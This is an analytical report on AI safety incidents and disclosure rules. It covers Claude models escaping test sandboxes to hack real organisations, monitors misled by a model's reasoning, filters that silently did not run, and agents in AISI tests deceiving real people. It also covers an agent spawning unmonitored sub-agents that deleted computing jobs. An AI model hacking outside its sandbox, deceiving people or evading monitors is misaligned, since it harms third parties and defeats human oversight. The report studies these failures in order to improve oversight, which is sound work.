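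The models ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking, because the tests were meant to measure what they could do. That is safe only if the test environment is sealed. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence.

Someone had written the assumption down, but in the model's prompt, which people had no reason to read. It should have been in a test plan shared by the two companies, with the name of the person who tested the connection and the date of the test. The error came from a misunderstanding between the companies, so having to fill in that name might well have exposed it.

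Either company could have tried to open an outside website from the test machine before each run, which takes seconds. Checking every possible route to the internet takes longer, but it is still a small job compared with runs that lasted 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as facts. An instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured, but a model wrongly told that it has no internet access has a reason to think that whatever it reaches must be part of the exercise.

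Checks after the event covered too few transcripts to make up for this. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, and the sampling rate was 0.2% in the area where the incidents happened, according to ai.rud.is (2026), a commentary on the August risk report. The three incidents comprised six runs, so if Anthropic sampled each run independently at that rate, it had about a 1.2% chance (1 − 0.998^6) of picking at least one of them. It would have needed to sample about 11% of runs for a 50% chance, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise what had happened.

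### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. This prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access. It started the review on 23 July and identified the three incidents the next day. The two affected organisations that it had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed anything.

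Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reported that this search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic had used AI agents for the search because there was so much material and it wanted to disclose quickly. It came across the missing set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

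US Representative Casar's office complained in a letter that the earliest incident, then thought to date from April, had gone undetected for roughly three months. The January incident had gone undetected for about seven months. The office also argued that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents, which is hard to dispute given the sampling rate.

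The first search could have missed incidents because Anthropic chose which runs to review based on its beliefs about which tests could reach the internet, and a wrong belief about this had caused the known incidents. The next search didn't depend on such beliefs. It covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. Its first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

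### What a search that finds nothing new can show

The value of that last result depends on how many incidents the search would miss. Let c be the chance that it catches any one incident. If k further incidents exist, and the search catches or misses each one independently, the chance that it misses all of them is (1 − c)^k. The table gives the largest k for which this chance is at least 5%, the threshold conventionally used in the rule of three.

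| Chance of catching each incident | Further incidents that could plausibly have escaped |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 20% | 13 |
| 5% | 58 |

A reader who doesn't know c can't choose a row. If c is zero for some kind of incident, the search places no limit on how many incidents of that kind there were.

The search found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, which is some evidence about c. A search that caught only 47% of incidents would still find all four 5% of the time, so c could plausibly be as low as 47%. At that rate, the search could have missed up to four further incidents. Dozens more of the same kind are therefore very unlikely, but there could be as many undiscovered incidents as known ones.

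Even this probably overstates how well the search works. Anthropic knew about the four incidents when it designed the scan, and all four happened in exercises from the same partner, so they provide little evidence about whether the scan would catch something different.

The two stages can also fail in different ways. The first could discard a transcript that contains no recognisable sign of internet access. The second relies on a model's reading of what another model wrote, and the writing can mislead it. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, which had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the actions and their results. The large search did catch this incident, but such a search is most likely to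 miss transcripts where the model's excuses for its actions are most persuasive.

Checking a random sample of the discarded transcripts couldn't rule out a handful of missed incidents. If reviewers read 10,000 of the 472 million and found none, the upper bound would still be 0.03%, or about 140,000 transcripts. It would be better to plant invented incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds. If it found all of 60 planted cases, its miss rate would probably be below 5%, and finding nothing new would then be strong evidence against even one more incident. This would hold only for incidents like the planted ones, so those would need to be varied.

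METR (2026) worded a similar result carefully. After what it called an initial scan of its own evaluations, it said that it "currently" had no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz cites the incidents to challenge a different claim, that Anthropic's monitoring would reveal very bad behavior by its models. He writes as though all 141,006 runs had open internet access, but that is the number Anthropic thought might have had it. His doubt about the monitoring still stands, because Anthropic didn't notice real break-ins until it went looking for them.

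### Filters that did not run

Anthropic began using its bioweapons classifiers in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, but until April 2026 they did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* takes its details from the August risk report. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of those vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the less sophisticated kind of attacker Anthropic worries about.

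A flag intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the failure produced no alerts.

Tests of how well a classifier works could not have revealed this. Let e be the share of harmful requests that the classifier blocks where it runs, and v the share of such requests that pass through it at all. The share that gets through is:

1 − e × v

If e is 95% and every request passes through the classifier, 5% of harmful requests succeed. If only 80% pass through it, 24% succeed, and improving the classifier to 99% would reduce that only to about 21%. Anthropic's rewards for finding ways around the classifiers produced knowledge about e, but the failure was in v. For a determined attacker who found the unfiltered route, v would be zero. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 one of its vendors could probably have hired such a person, for instance to do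 red-teaming.

The February risk report should have included this assumption, but Anthropic now writes that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The report could have listed every route by which people reach a model and, for each, whether the classifiers ran and who had confirmed it.

Only Anthropic could have checked. An engineer could have sent a test prompt that the classifiers should block through each route, and repeated this whenever the configuration changed. This would have taken perhaps a few minutes per route, but somebody who had forgotten about the contractors' platforms would have left them out of the test too. Comparing the number of exchanges the models handled with the number the classifiers examined would have revealed the omission even then, since 133 million exchanges over eleven months is about 400,000 a day. This would have taken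 more engineering, but not much for a company already running the classifiers.

The lack of alerts was a clue that the classifiers weren't working. Some of these contractors had the job of asking for dangerous material, so working classifiers should have raised alerts about them regularly. Anyone who had counted alerts by platform would have seen none from this group.

The Next Web does not explain how Anthropic discovered the gap. In April 2026, an outside tip revealed a separate failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work. One was Claude Mythos Preview, which was exposed for about two weeks without blocking by biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The episode shows that some contractors were willing to break the rules, though nothing suggests they were interested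 in weapons.

### The review for misuse and the corrected verdict

Anthropic had the raw transcripts, so it could look for misuse afterwards. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 over everything the humans had written during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams on the same infrastructure | 757 | – |
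| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All |

Staff found a few conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short.

This is fairly good evidence about the 62 but weaker evidence about the red-teaming transcripts, which matter because Anthropic thought an attacker could have used red-teaming as cover. If the 30 came from the 378 flagged transcripts, a random sample of that size would have had a 5% chance of containing no real misuse even if 34 of the 378 were real misuse. Reading the other 348 would have taken a few people a few days at most. The review also depends on Sonnet 5's miss rate, just as the search for break-ins depends on the catch rate of its two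 stages.

In his commentary, Mowshowitz agrees that long collaboration with a model adds more risk than a single exchange, but points out that someone stuck on one step may need only one answer, so the short conversations may be less reassuring than they seem. However, an attacker would have had to know that the filters were off, or be lucky, and few people attempt such weapons at all. Anthropic's conclusion is probably right, but it depends as much on the rarity of attackers as on the review.

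Anthropic then took the unusual step of correcting its earlier report. It had rated the risk that its models posed in February as "very low", based on what it knew at the time, and now rates that risk as "low". The February report had already called the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons low, so the correction presumably concerns known kinds of weapon.

The correction could have stopped at the one gap, but Anthropic also wrote that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This is the more important admission. A safeguard that fails silently for eleven months is evidence about how well the company checks its safeguards in general, and the August report contains other examples:

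- An employee's agent started further agents that no monitoring covered, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. According to ai.rud.is, the deletion was how anyone found out.
- Parts of several models' private reasoning had influenced their rewards in training, which Anthropic works to prevent. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's statement that it had previously believed it had removed almost all the sources of this leakage, only to find more.

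In each case, the company had a safeguard or rule but was mistaken about how much it covered. Anthropic says it disclosed the failures partly so other developers would look for the same gaps. The Next Web notes that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, but that doesn't show the rivals' safeguards were working.

### When the assumption is about the model

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an outwardly similar incident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, including attempts to deceive them. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it said that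 harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on people being alert.

The network worked as AISI intended, with internet access allowed so that agents could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable attacker could do. AISI assumed, without verifying it, that the agents would use this access only for the exercise. It did not tell them to stay within the exercise, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

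That judgement should have had an expiry date. It would have taken little effort to write down that internet access was acceptable for a given year's models and that somebody must review this before testing a stronger one. The review would have been harder than a connection test, because a single trial can't establish how a model will behave in an unfamiliar situation. The 21% is also a shaky estimate. Some agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online, so the nine runs were not independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the permitted limits, although this doesn't explain all the cases.

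Anthropic, which had trained Mythos 5, was better placed to check its conduct, but the company's tests before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe. None of them was a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. When Anthropic built one afterwards, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs. These rates are hard to apply to real use, because the test was designed to provoke bad behaviour and the models that misbehaved had said they thought, correctly, that the situation was fake. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behave better because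 of improved training or because they recognise the test.

The same question affects Anthropic's own incidents. In July, the company described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had written that they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

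Although an engineer can confirm that a network is sealed, nobody can yet confirm that a model will behave well if it isn't. AISI is therefore adding detailed controls on what its test machines can reach, and monitoring that can block an action during a test, so that it no longer depends on the model's conduct. In its own incident, general security monitoring detected unusual traffic within about three days, and AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. Anthropic has added similar monitoring.

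Both organisations have also sought reviews from METR. Anthropic agreed to an investigation of at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the known incidents. AISI was still settling the scope of its review when it published its report. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since given METR researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees. Outsiders with that access can test whether a safeguard is running, which they could not have done by reading the February report.

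## What laws and standards require developers to say about unknowns

Anthropic's February risk report left out the contractors' platforms because the company had not thought of them as a source of risk. A disclosure rule can't make a developer report a gap it hasn't noticed, but it can make the developer write down what its conclusions depend on, which gives somebody a reason to check those assumptions. Among the main European and American rules for general-purpose AI, only the EU's Code of Practice clearly requires this, and the full documents go to a regulator, not the public. The US government's voluntary framework recommends similar records. Laws in California, New York and Illinois follow one template. They require large developers to publish safety frameworks and summaries of risk assessments but don't specifically require them to describe uncertainty.

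### NIST's voluntary framework

NIST publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework for organisations that build or use AI. Its Map section covers working out what a system is for and what could go wrong, and its Measure section covers assessing those risks. A companion Playbook suggests actions for each recommendation.

In MAP 2.2, NIST recommends that organisations document a system's "knowledge limits" and how people will use and oversee its output, in enough detail to support decisions. By "knowledge limits", NIST seems mainly to mean the limits of the system itself, such as conditions it was not designed for, rather than everything its assessors don't know. The suggested actions include recording which settings fall outside the system's intended use, what data and other systems it depends on, and what connections it has to outside networks such as the internet.

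A record of internet connections might not have prevented the break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests, because the company would have written that the test machines were offline. MAP 2.3 addresses the problem more directly, because it includes setting up processes to check that assumptions about where a system will be used are still accurate. It also covers proxies, so an employer that wants to predict a quality nobody can observe, such as "hireability", should record what it measured instead.

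MEASURE 1.1 is closer to a general duty to admit ignorance. It recommends measuring the most significant risks first and properly documenting any that "will not – or cannot – be measured". The Playbook adds two suggestions from NIST:

- Justify each decision not to measure a risk. "Nobody can ethically test whether a novice's weapon would work" describes a lasting limit, whereas "we ran out of time" describes a gap that the developer could close before release.
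- Record how the organisation chose its metrics, including those it considered but did not use. This makes selective reporting easier to spot. If Anthropic had considered reporting the number of harmful answers in the Claude 2 card, for instance, it would have listed that figure as unused.

These suggestions are sensible, and a small company could follow them in an afternoon. But the duty to justify applies only to risks that the organisation identified under Map, so it doesn't cover risks that nobody thought of. Most of the advice also concerns keeping records, which a company could do without publishing anything.

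NIST also says a "no-go" decision "may be considered" if mapping a system's risks is prohibitively difficult. This is weak advice, but following it would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy the system, as Anthropic's policy did for Claude Opus 4. As of July 2026, NIST was updating version 1.0 of the framework and planned to revise the Playbook afterwards, so the wording of these recommendations may change.

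### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Article 55 adds further duties for models with systemic risk, which are the most capable models, whose harms could spread widely. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety and security chapter that sets out how to meet these extra duties. Companies that sign it must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, generally by the time they release a model. Four of the required contents deal with unknowns:

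- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins;
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- the uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems;
- the limitations of the safety measures.

A safety margin is the distance a developer keeps between its estimate of a risk and the level it considers unacceptable. The European Commission's published text requires the margin to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, for weaknesses in the assessment such as poor prompting, and for safeguards being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". The gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers shows that safeguard failure is a realistic worry. A developer that takes the requirement seriously has to consider how large the risk would be if its filters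 were off.

A developer must update its report if any of the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold are met. Suppose a developer argues that its alignment tests are reliable because the model rarely recognises them. It could name a rise in evaluation awareness as a condition, and would then have to reconsider after a measurement like the 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2. Other grounds for an update include serious incidents, near misses and developments that undermine the external validity of the tests. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. These reviews are meant to catch outdated judgements such as AISI's that its test agents could safely have internet access.

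The Code's clearest requirement to disclose unknowns applies to reports of serious incidents. If a company doesn't yet have some of the required information, it must record that in its report. This lets the company report quickly without guessing, and regulators can see what to ask next.

Signatories must also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Samples let a reader judge whether a test measured what it was supposed to, for example whether an automatic grader counted a warning as a harmful answer. But if the grader got 10% of answers wrong, there would be a 59% chance (0.9^5) that five samples included none of its mistakes.

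The Code also has gaps. Its item on uncertainties and assumptions covers how people will use the model, while the Code addresses doubts about the tests mainly through the safety margin. Developers may also express their risk estimates in words. One format the Code lists as acceptable is "probability: unlikely", and "unlikely" is the word that made Anthropic's August ratings hard to interpret. A Model Report could therefore contain every required item and still leave the AI Office unsure whether the developer meant 5% or 40%.

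### What the EU can enforce

The Code is a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, though under its own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reported that Meta declined to sign in 2025, citing "legal uncertainties". Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties in some other way.

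The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and require corrective measures. It can also make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Since the fines are for breaching the Act, the Commission would presumably have to show that a signatory had failed to assess or reduce its risks properly, not just that it had left a section of its Model Report blank.

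So far, the European Commission has preferred to talk with companies. Its official FAQ answer, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, describes technical discussions with companies as its first tool. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for companies whose models carry systemic risk. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told AI companies to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

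Regulators may not learn of problems in time. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet Yicai. The article also reports that the Act's separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems will not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

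### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million (text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). These large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments, the results and how much outsiders took part.

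The list of required contents has no item for uncertainties, assumptions or things the developer did not test. A developer could meet the requirements by writing that it had carried out its assessments, that the model was below every threshold and that one outside group had helped. Better disclosure is "encouraged, but not required". The law also defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. This definition excludes dangers nobody could have foreseen.

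SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk is the closest thing in the law to a duty to state limits. A developer that called a risk "very low" while knowing that its main test was faulty might well break this rule, so it has a reason to mention the fault. However, the ban does not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic believed its classifiers were running when it published its February rating. If anyone challenged a statement like that, the dispute would probably be about whether making it without checking was reasonable.

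Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. Developers may amend a report later but don't have to record what they haven't found out. The definition of an incident is narrow and mostly requires deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage. Anthropic's accidental break-ins at outside organisations would probably not have qualified. They might have qualified under the EU's Code, which covers serious cybersecurity breaches and gives companies five days to report them.

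New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three states' laws as using the same core template, so New York's reports will probably look much like California's. The final version of the RAISE Act has a shorter incident-reporting deadline of 72 hours but does not require an independent audit (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

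One passage in New York's negotiations did mention unknowns. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor's memo on signing the bill, under which a developer's incident report could "describe limitations on the frontier developer's knowledge" if an unrelated party had modified the model. This would allow but not require developers to report what they don't know, and it would apply only where they have an obvious excuse for not knowing.

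Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes transparency reports with almost the same contents as California's. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the law's main addition is an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028, which has no equivalent in the other two states.

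The auditors will check whether developers follow their own published protocols, according to the law firm Akerman. This could make disclosing limits an enforceable duty, but only if the developer has promised to do it. An auditor will find much more to criticise at a company that has committed in its framework to listing every untested assumption than at one with a vague framework.

| Rule | Status | Statement of uncertainties or limits | Main reader | Incident reports | Outside check |
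|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Voluntary | Recommended, including unmeasured risks | The organisation itself | Recommended as internal records | Recommended |
| EU Code | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Required | AI Office | Required, noting missing facts | AI Office can test models |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No explicit duty | Public | Within 15 days | No audit |
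| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | No item in the shared template | Public | Within 72 hours | No audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 2027 | No item in the shared template | Public | Required | Annual audit from 2028 |

The state laws mainly cover frameworks, summaries and incidents. The outgoing American rule for clinical software is much more specific about limits, but it applies to a different kind of product.

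### No standard for an adequate statement

Even the rules that require developers to describe their uncertainty don't specify how good the description must be. "Our tests may not reflect real-world use" and "we tested only in English, and 30% of our users write in other languages" both state a limit, but the second is specific enough for a reader to act on.

Safety margins have the same problem. The Code requires a margin to be "appropriate", which gives developers a lot of discretion. Suppose a developer considers a model unacceptable if it could score 60% on a dangerous task. The developer thinks better prompting might add 12 points to the measured score, and chance might account for another 5. Adding the two gives a margin of 17 points, so the model must score below 43%. Treating them as independent errors and combining them by the usual formula gives a margin of √(12² + 5²), or 13 points,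 so the model must score below 47%. A model that scores 45% fails by the first method and passes by the second, and a developer could defend either method as appropriate.

METR's (2025) example framework for companies following the Code summarises this step as applying margins "based on uncertainty levels". The principle is right, but a developer still has to decide how many points of margin to apply for a given level of uncertainty.

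Regulators could narrow the range of acceptable answers. The New York office in charge of the RAISE Act can adopt rules to implement it, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The AI Office can compare a Model Report with test data and the model itself, and companies would soon learn from these checks what it accepts. Regulators could also help by adopting one of the proposed formats for recording limits, since a form with a box for the languages tested is harder to fill with generalities.

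### Redaction and omission

The Code requires companies to tell the regulator much more than the public. Companies must give the AI Office an unredacted Model Report unless national security law prevents it. They need to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms, but unlike the Model Report, it does not have to explain uncertainties.

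This arrangement has a good justification, because a precise description of a limit can help attackers exploit it. If Anthropic had discovered the gap in its classifiers in February and published it before fixing it, attackers would have known which platform to try. But a hospital or bank choosing a model can't take a limit into account if only a regulator has read about it.

In California, developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Similarly, METR's November review of Anthropic included a table of the evidence METR couldn't discuss.

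But a developer must give a redaction notice only when it removes something from a document. SB 53 requires just a summary of each risk assessment, so a developer can leave a limit out of the summary without redacting anything. It then doesn't have to explain the omission to the reader, unless the omission makes the summary misleading.

### Liability

Lawyers have reason to advise developers to write as little as possible. If a model causes harm through a weakness on its developer's published list of limits, the list could be used in court as evidence that the developer knew, like the engineer's email in the advice that Casper and colleagues quoted.

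A developer can also protect itself by disclaiming everything. Rules against misleading statements penalise unjustified confidence more readily than excessive caution, so a sentence such as "our evaluations may not capture all risks" is very safe to publish. Akerman compares the Illinois law to federal securities laws because both require disclosure and leave the public to judge. But a disclaimer that is true of every model ever released can't help the public choose between them.

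Both habits are rational, and they produce similar documents. A developer that writes "we have not tested whether our filters cover every platform" creates evidence against itself and invites awkward questions, while a general disclaimer avoids both problems.

Existing rules reduce these incentives a little. SB 53's good-faith exception protects developers that make honest mistakes, and the Code's signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Applying the same principle to specific statements of limits would make candour less risky, though it shouldn't excuse a company that described a danger accurately and then ignored it.

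In New York, fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois has the same limits. The EU's maximum for a developer with annual turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. A large company might treat an American fine as a minor expense and worry more about the publicity from a violation.

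### Evidence on compliance

There is little public evidence on how fully developers comply. When California's legislature passed SB 53, it found that major developers were already publishing safety frameworks, but that not all developers were reporting consistently and sufficiently. That finding describes voluntary reporting before the law, so it can't show whether the law improved reporting.

The European Commission reports that most of the relevant companies have signed the Code and are implementing it. The Commission has held discussions with them since 2025, so it is in a good position to know, but "implementing" could mean anything from writing a first draft to completing a thorough Model Report. Outsiders can't check which, because the full reports are confidential. They can check American transparency reports against the list in SB 53, but a developer could include every required summary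 without disclosing what it didn't know.

More evidence should arrive soon. From January 2027, California must publish an annual report of aggregated, anonymized information on critical safety incidents. It will show how many incidents developers reported but not how many they missed. The Illinois audits should be more informative about compliance, and the law includes requirements for publishing their results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The first audits will cover developers' conduct under frameworks they wrote themselves, probably knowing that an auditor would later check whether they had followed them.

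## Formats for recording a limit, with a worked entry

The rules that require developers to describe their uncertainty do not specify a format, so a developer can often comply with a sentence that would be true of any model. Researchers have proposed formats that would make it harder to rely on such sentences. Climate scientists and doctors have used comparable scales for years, and researchers have tested those scales on readers far more than anything designed for AI.

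### The AI Risk Report Card

Wilson and colleagues found that most evaluations of AI hiring tools gave no estimate of variability, and designed the one-page AI Risk Report Card to show what those evaluations leave out. The card describes an activity and a possible consequence. It separately rates the severity of the consequence, the variation due to chance and the epistemic uncertainty, and ends with an overall level of risk.

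Their example is a language model called GritLM, which ranked the CVs of equally qualified men whose names suggested they were Black or white. Wilson and colleagues measured the harm as disparate impact, which is the selection rate of the less successful group divided by that of the more successful group. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 indicates discrimination.

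The ratio fell below 0.8 in 55% of the simulated screenings, with a 95% interval from 54% to 57%. This interval accounts only for chance. With another common threshold, 0.67, the share was 21%, so the choice of threshold mattered more than ten times as much as chance. Wilson and colleagues suggest reporting that the probability of harm is between about 20% and 57%. Even that range leaves a lot out, because they tried only two thresholds and one measure of fairness. They acknowledge that nobody could work through every combination.

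The example card describes the variability as "minimal", which could mislead an employer. Wilson and colleagues use that word because the average ratio barely changes from one large sample to another. But in single screenings the ratio ranged from 0.04 to 1, so an employer with one vacancy could get a ratio anywhere in that range.

The overall rating also combines harm and uncertainty, which the rest of the card keeps separate. Wilson and colleagues rate the example "very high risk" because the harm is moderate and the uncertainty is high. Anthropic's August rating of "low" had the same problem, though readers of the card can at least see both parts just above the overall rating.

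### Rating the strength of knowledge

For epistemic uncertainty, the card relies on criteria that the risk researchers Roger Flage and Terje Aven published in 2009. An assessor considers four things:

| Criterion | Strong knowledge | Weak knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Very reasonable | Strong simplifications |
| Data | Plentiful and reliable | Missing or unreliable |
| Experts | Broadly agree | Do not agree |
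| Understanding | Good, with models that predict accurately | Poor, with no models or bad ones |

Knowledge is strong only if it meets all four conditions for strength, and weak if it meets any condition for weakness. Otherwise it is moderate. Good data can't compensate for an unreasonable assumption. This is sensible because NASA's equation for Columbia was based on data, but none of it covered debris of the right size.

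Wilson and colleagues rated the knowledge in their own example as weak, partly because they had simplified how employers use such tools and left out any human reviewer. They stress that the rating doesn't measure the quality of an assessment. A careful assessor with very little data should report weak knowledge, while a sloppier one with better data might report stronger knowledge. If managers don't understand this, their assessors will learn to avoid rating knowledge as weak.

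Understanding of large language models is poor, so on a strict reading of the criteria, nearly every assessment of one rests on weak knowledge. A rating that is almost always the same doesn't help anyone choose between two models. Recording the four answers separately is better because it distinguishes a chatbot tested in all its users' languages from one tested only in English.

### Scales from climate science and medicine

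The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses one scale for the quality of knowledge and another for probability. It rates its confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high", based on how much good evidence exists and how well that evidence agrees. Where it can estimate a probability, it uses words with fixed meanings, so "very likely" means at least 90%.

Defining probability words doesn't help readers who never look up the definitions. A 2014 study by David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's probability words on the public in 24 countries. People generally took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range next to the word brought their interpretations closer to the IPCC's definitions. A developer that writes "very unlikely" in a risk report should therefore print the range each time, not just in a glossary.

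Medicine's main scale, GRADE, rates how much certainty a body of evidence supports about a treatment's effect, from "high" to "very low". Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" and evidence from observational studies usually starts at "low". Reviewers then lower the rating if the studies had flaws, if their results conflict, if the estimate is imprecise, if unfavourable results probably went unpublished, or if the evidence is indirect, meaning that it comes from patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from those the decision is about.

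GRADE is designed for questions that many studies have addressed. Someone assessing an AI system often has one test of one model, and the developer may replace that model within months, so four grades of certainty would be of limited use. GRADE's list of reasons for a grade would be much more useful. An entry that reads "low certainty" gives a clinic nothing to act on unless it adds a reason, such as "indirect, because nurses wrote the test questions."

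GRADE reviewers often present their ratings in a summary table next to the main results. Sarah Rosenbaum, Claire Glenton and Andrew Oxman ran two small randomised trials of such tables in 2010. Readers who had the table found the key results faster and answered more questions about them correctly.

### Evaluation Cards and Anthropic's advice

Wilson and colleagues' card needs an assessor to sit down and fill it in. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, argue that developers have never widely adopted documentation of that kind, because it duplicates work they already do for model and system cards. They built software that collects published test results and flags what is missing. It covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, and for each one it shows:

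- whether the published settings are enough for somebody else to rerun the test;
- how much of the benchmark's documentation exists;
- whether the developer or an outsider reported the score;
- whether scores from different sources or test setups disagree.

Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of benchmark results lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. For the median benchmark, only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for was available. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time. Where developers and outsiders had tested the same model on the same benchmark, developers supplied none of the basic settings, while outsiders supplied 17% of them on average.

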